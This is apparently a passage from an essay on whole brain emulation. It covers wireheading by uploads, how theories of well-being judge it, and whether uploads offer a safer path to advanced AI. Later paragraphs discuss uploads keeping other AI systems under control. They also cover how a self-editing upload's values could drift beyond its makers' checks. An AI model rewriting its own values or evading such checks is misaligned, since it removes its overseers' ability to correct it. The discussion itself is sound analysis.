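Emma's makers might try to compensate her with large amounts of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that companies probably wouldn't bother, just as most meat buyers won't pay extra to give a cow a happy life. This is their weakest reply, since write access might make pleasure very cheap to provide. Their other two are that being kind to someone doesn't cancel a wrong done to her, and that pleasure for the latest Emma does nothing for the ones her makers deleted.

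Many safeguards against wireheading would use the same tools as control by others. Emma's makers also watch her constantly, weaken her ability to change her values and make her averse to thinking about them. If Anna locks her own settings for her own sake, with a right of appeal, she is more like someone who gives a friend her car keys before drinking. But an owner could claim to be protecting her, and could edit her until she agreed. Her consent would be meaningful only if she gave it before anyone else had access to her.

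### Whether wireheading would be bad for the upload

The safeguards described so far are based on the assumption that wireheading harms the upload. Philosophers usually divide theories of what makes a life go well into three kinds, which differ on whether wireheading is harmful.

| Theory | Wireheading with intense pleasure | Wireheading with craving and little pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist: only pleasure and pain count | Good, and perhaps better than ordinary life | Worse than an ordinary happy life |
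| Desire-based: getting what you want counts | Depends on which desires count | Depends on which desires count |
| Objective list: friendship, knowledge and achievement count too | Probably bad, because it gives up nearly everything else on the list | Bad |

A hedonist can't tell whether Anna is doing well from how often she stimulates herself, because she may want the stimulation without liking it. Setting aside her children's welfare, a hedonist should be glad for her if she has found a site that gives lasting bliss, but should want her to stop if it gives mostly craving. If the emulation isn't conscious, then on this view nothing it does is good or bad for it.

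Parfit tested desire-based theories with an imagined drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake up every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy. If every satisfied desire makes your life better, becoming addicted would greatly improve it. Parfit found this hard to believe, and thought it more plausible to count only desires about how your life goes as a whole. By that standard, wireheading is bad for Anna if she wanted a life with her family in it. But wireheading might also change what she wants from her life as a whole, and defenders of the theory would then have to decide whether her earlier or her later wishes count.

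Objective-list theories of well-being support the most familiar verdict, that wireheading is a loss, but even on these theories the size of the loss depends on what the upload gives up. Anna would lose her friends and her work, while a stolen copy with no friends, freedom or prospect of rescue would lose much less.

Wireheading that brings craving without much pleasure is therefore bad on nearly every plausible view, but these views disagree about blissful wireheading. Friends who restore an upload from a backup to end a miserable compulsion can justify doing so on almost any of them. If the upload is blissful, their justification depends on a theory that the upload may reject.

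### Uploads as a safer route to advanced intelligence

Some people hope that uploads could make advanced AI less dangerous. Nobody knows how to write human values into a machine reliably, but an accurate copy of a decent person would have them from the start. It could run faster, copy itself, improve its own abilities and work on keeping other AI systems under control.

Uploads will probably arrive too late, and they would be expensive. At $75,000 an hour for its chips, one emulation running at normal speed would cost as much as 375 living experts paid $200 an hour each.

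Researchers also disagree about whether attempting emulation would do harm. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) argues that any project able to copy a whole person would reach dangerous capabilities well before it succeeded. The project would first learn to reproduce the parts of the brain that make people intelligent, and AI developers could use those parts without the ones that make people kind. Researchers might also fill gaps in the model with machine learning, which could make it more capable without making it more human. On this argument, the research does harm until it completely succeeds, and it will most likely stop before then.

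*Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that early results from work on uploading could be beneficial, because neuroscience might produce fast brain-computer interfaces long before it produces an upload, and those interfaces might help make AI safe. Whether partial success is good or bad therefore depends on what researchers learn first.

A commenter on the 2026 post accepts its argument about projects that aim to emulate a human, but defends mapping whole brains, using Byrnes's division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The commenter argues that the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a complete map would add little to it because small studies can already investigate it. The steering subsystem has a few thousand specialised groups of neurons behind drives such as compassion. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so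 describing 3,000 would take 300 years. A map could help researchers choose which to study first, and so help people design an AI with kinder motives.

The post responds that people have often promised a lot of safety in return for slightly faster AI, with bad results. That record is a good reason to be suspicious of such promises, but it is little evidence about connectomes in particular. The case for harm also assumes that the brain contains something AI developers still lack. They have made very rapid progress while borrowing little from recent neuroscience, and the further they get, the less they could gain from a partial emulation.

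Even a perfect upload might not keep its human values for long. To keep up with advanced AI, it would need to become much more intelligent than the person it was copied from, and nobody knows what that would do to a person. Antidepressants and lack of sleep can noticeably change how people feel and behave, and adding new cortex would be a far bigger change. The upload could test each edit on a copy and reject any that altered its values. But it would have to judge a mind more intelligent than its own, and after a hundred edits the upload making those judgments would itself have changed.

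An upload's makers could prevent it from wireheading by denying it write access to its own emulated brain. Its values would then change only in the ways that people's values ordinarily do, but it would be no more intelligent than the person they had copied. If they gave it enough access to redesign its own intelligence, it could almost certainly alter its dopamine neurons as well.
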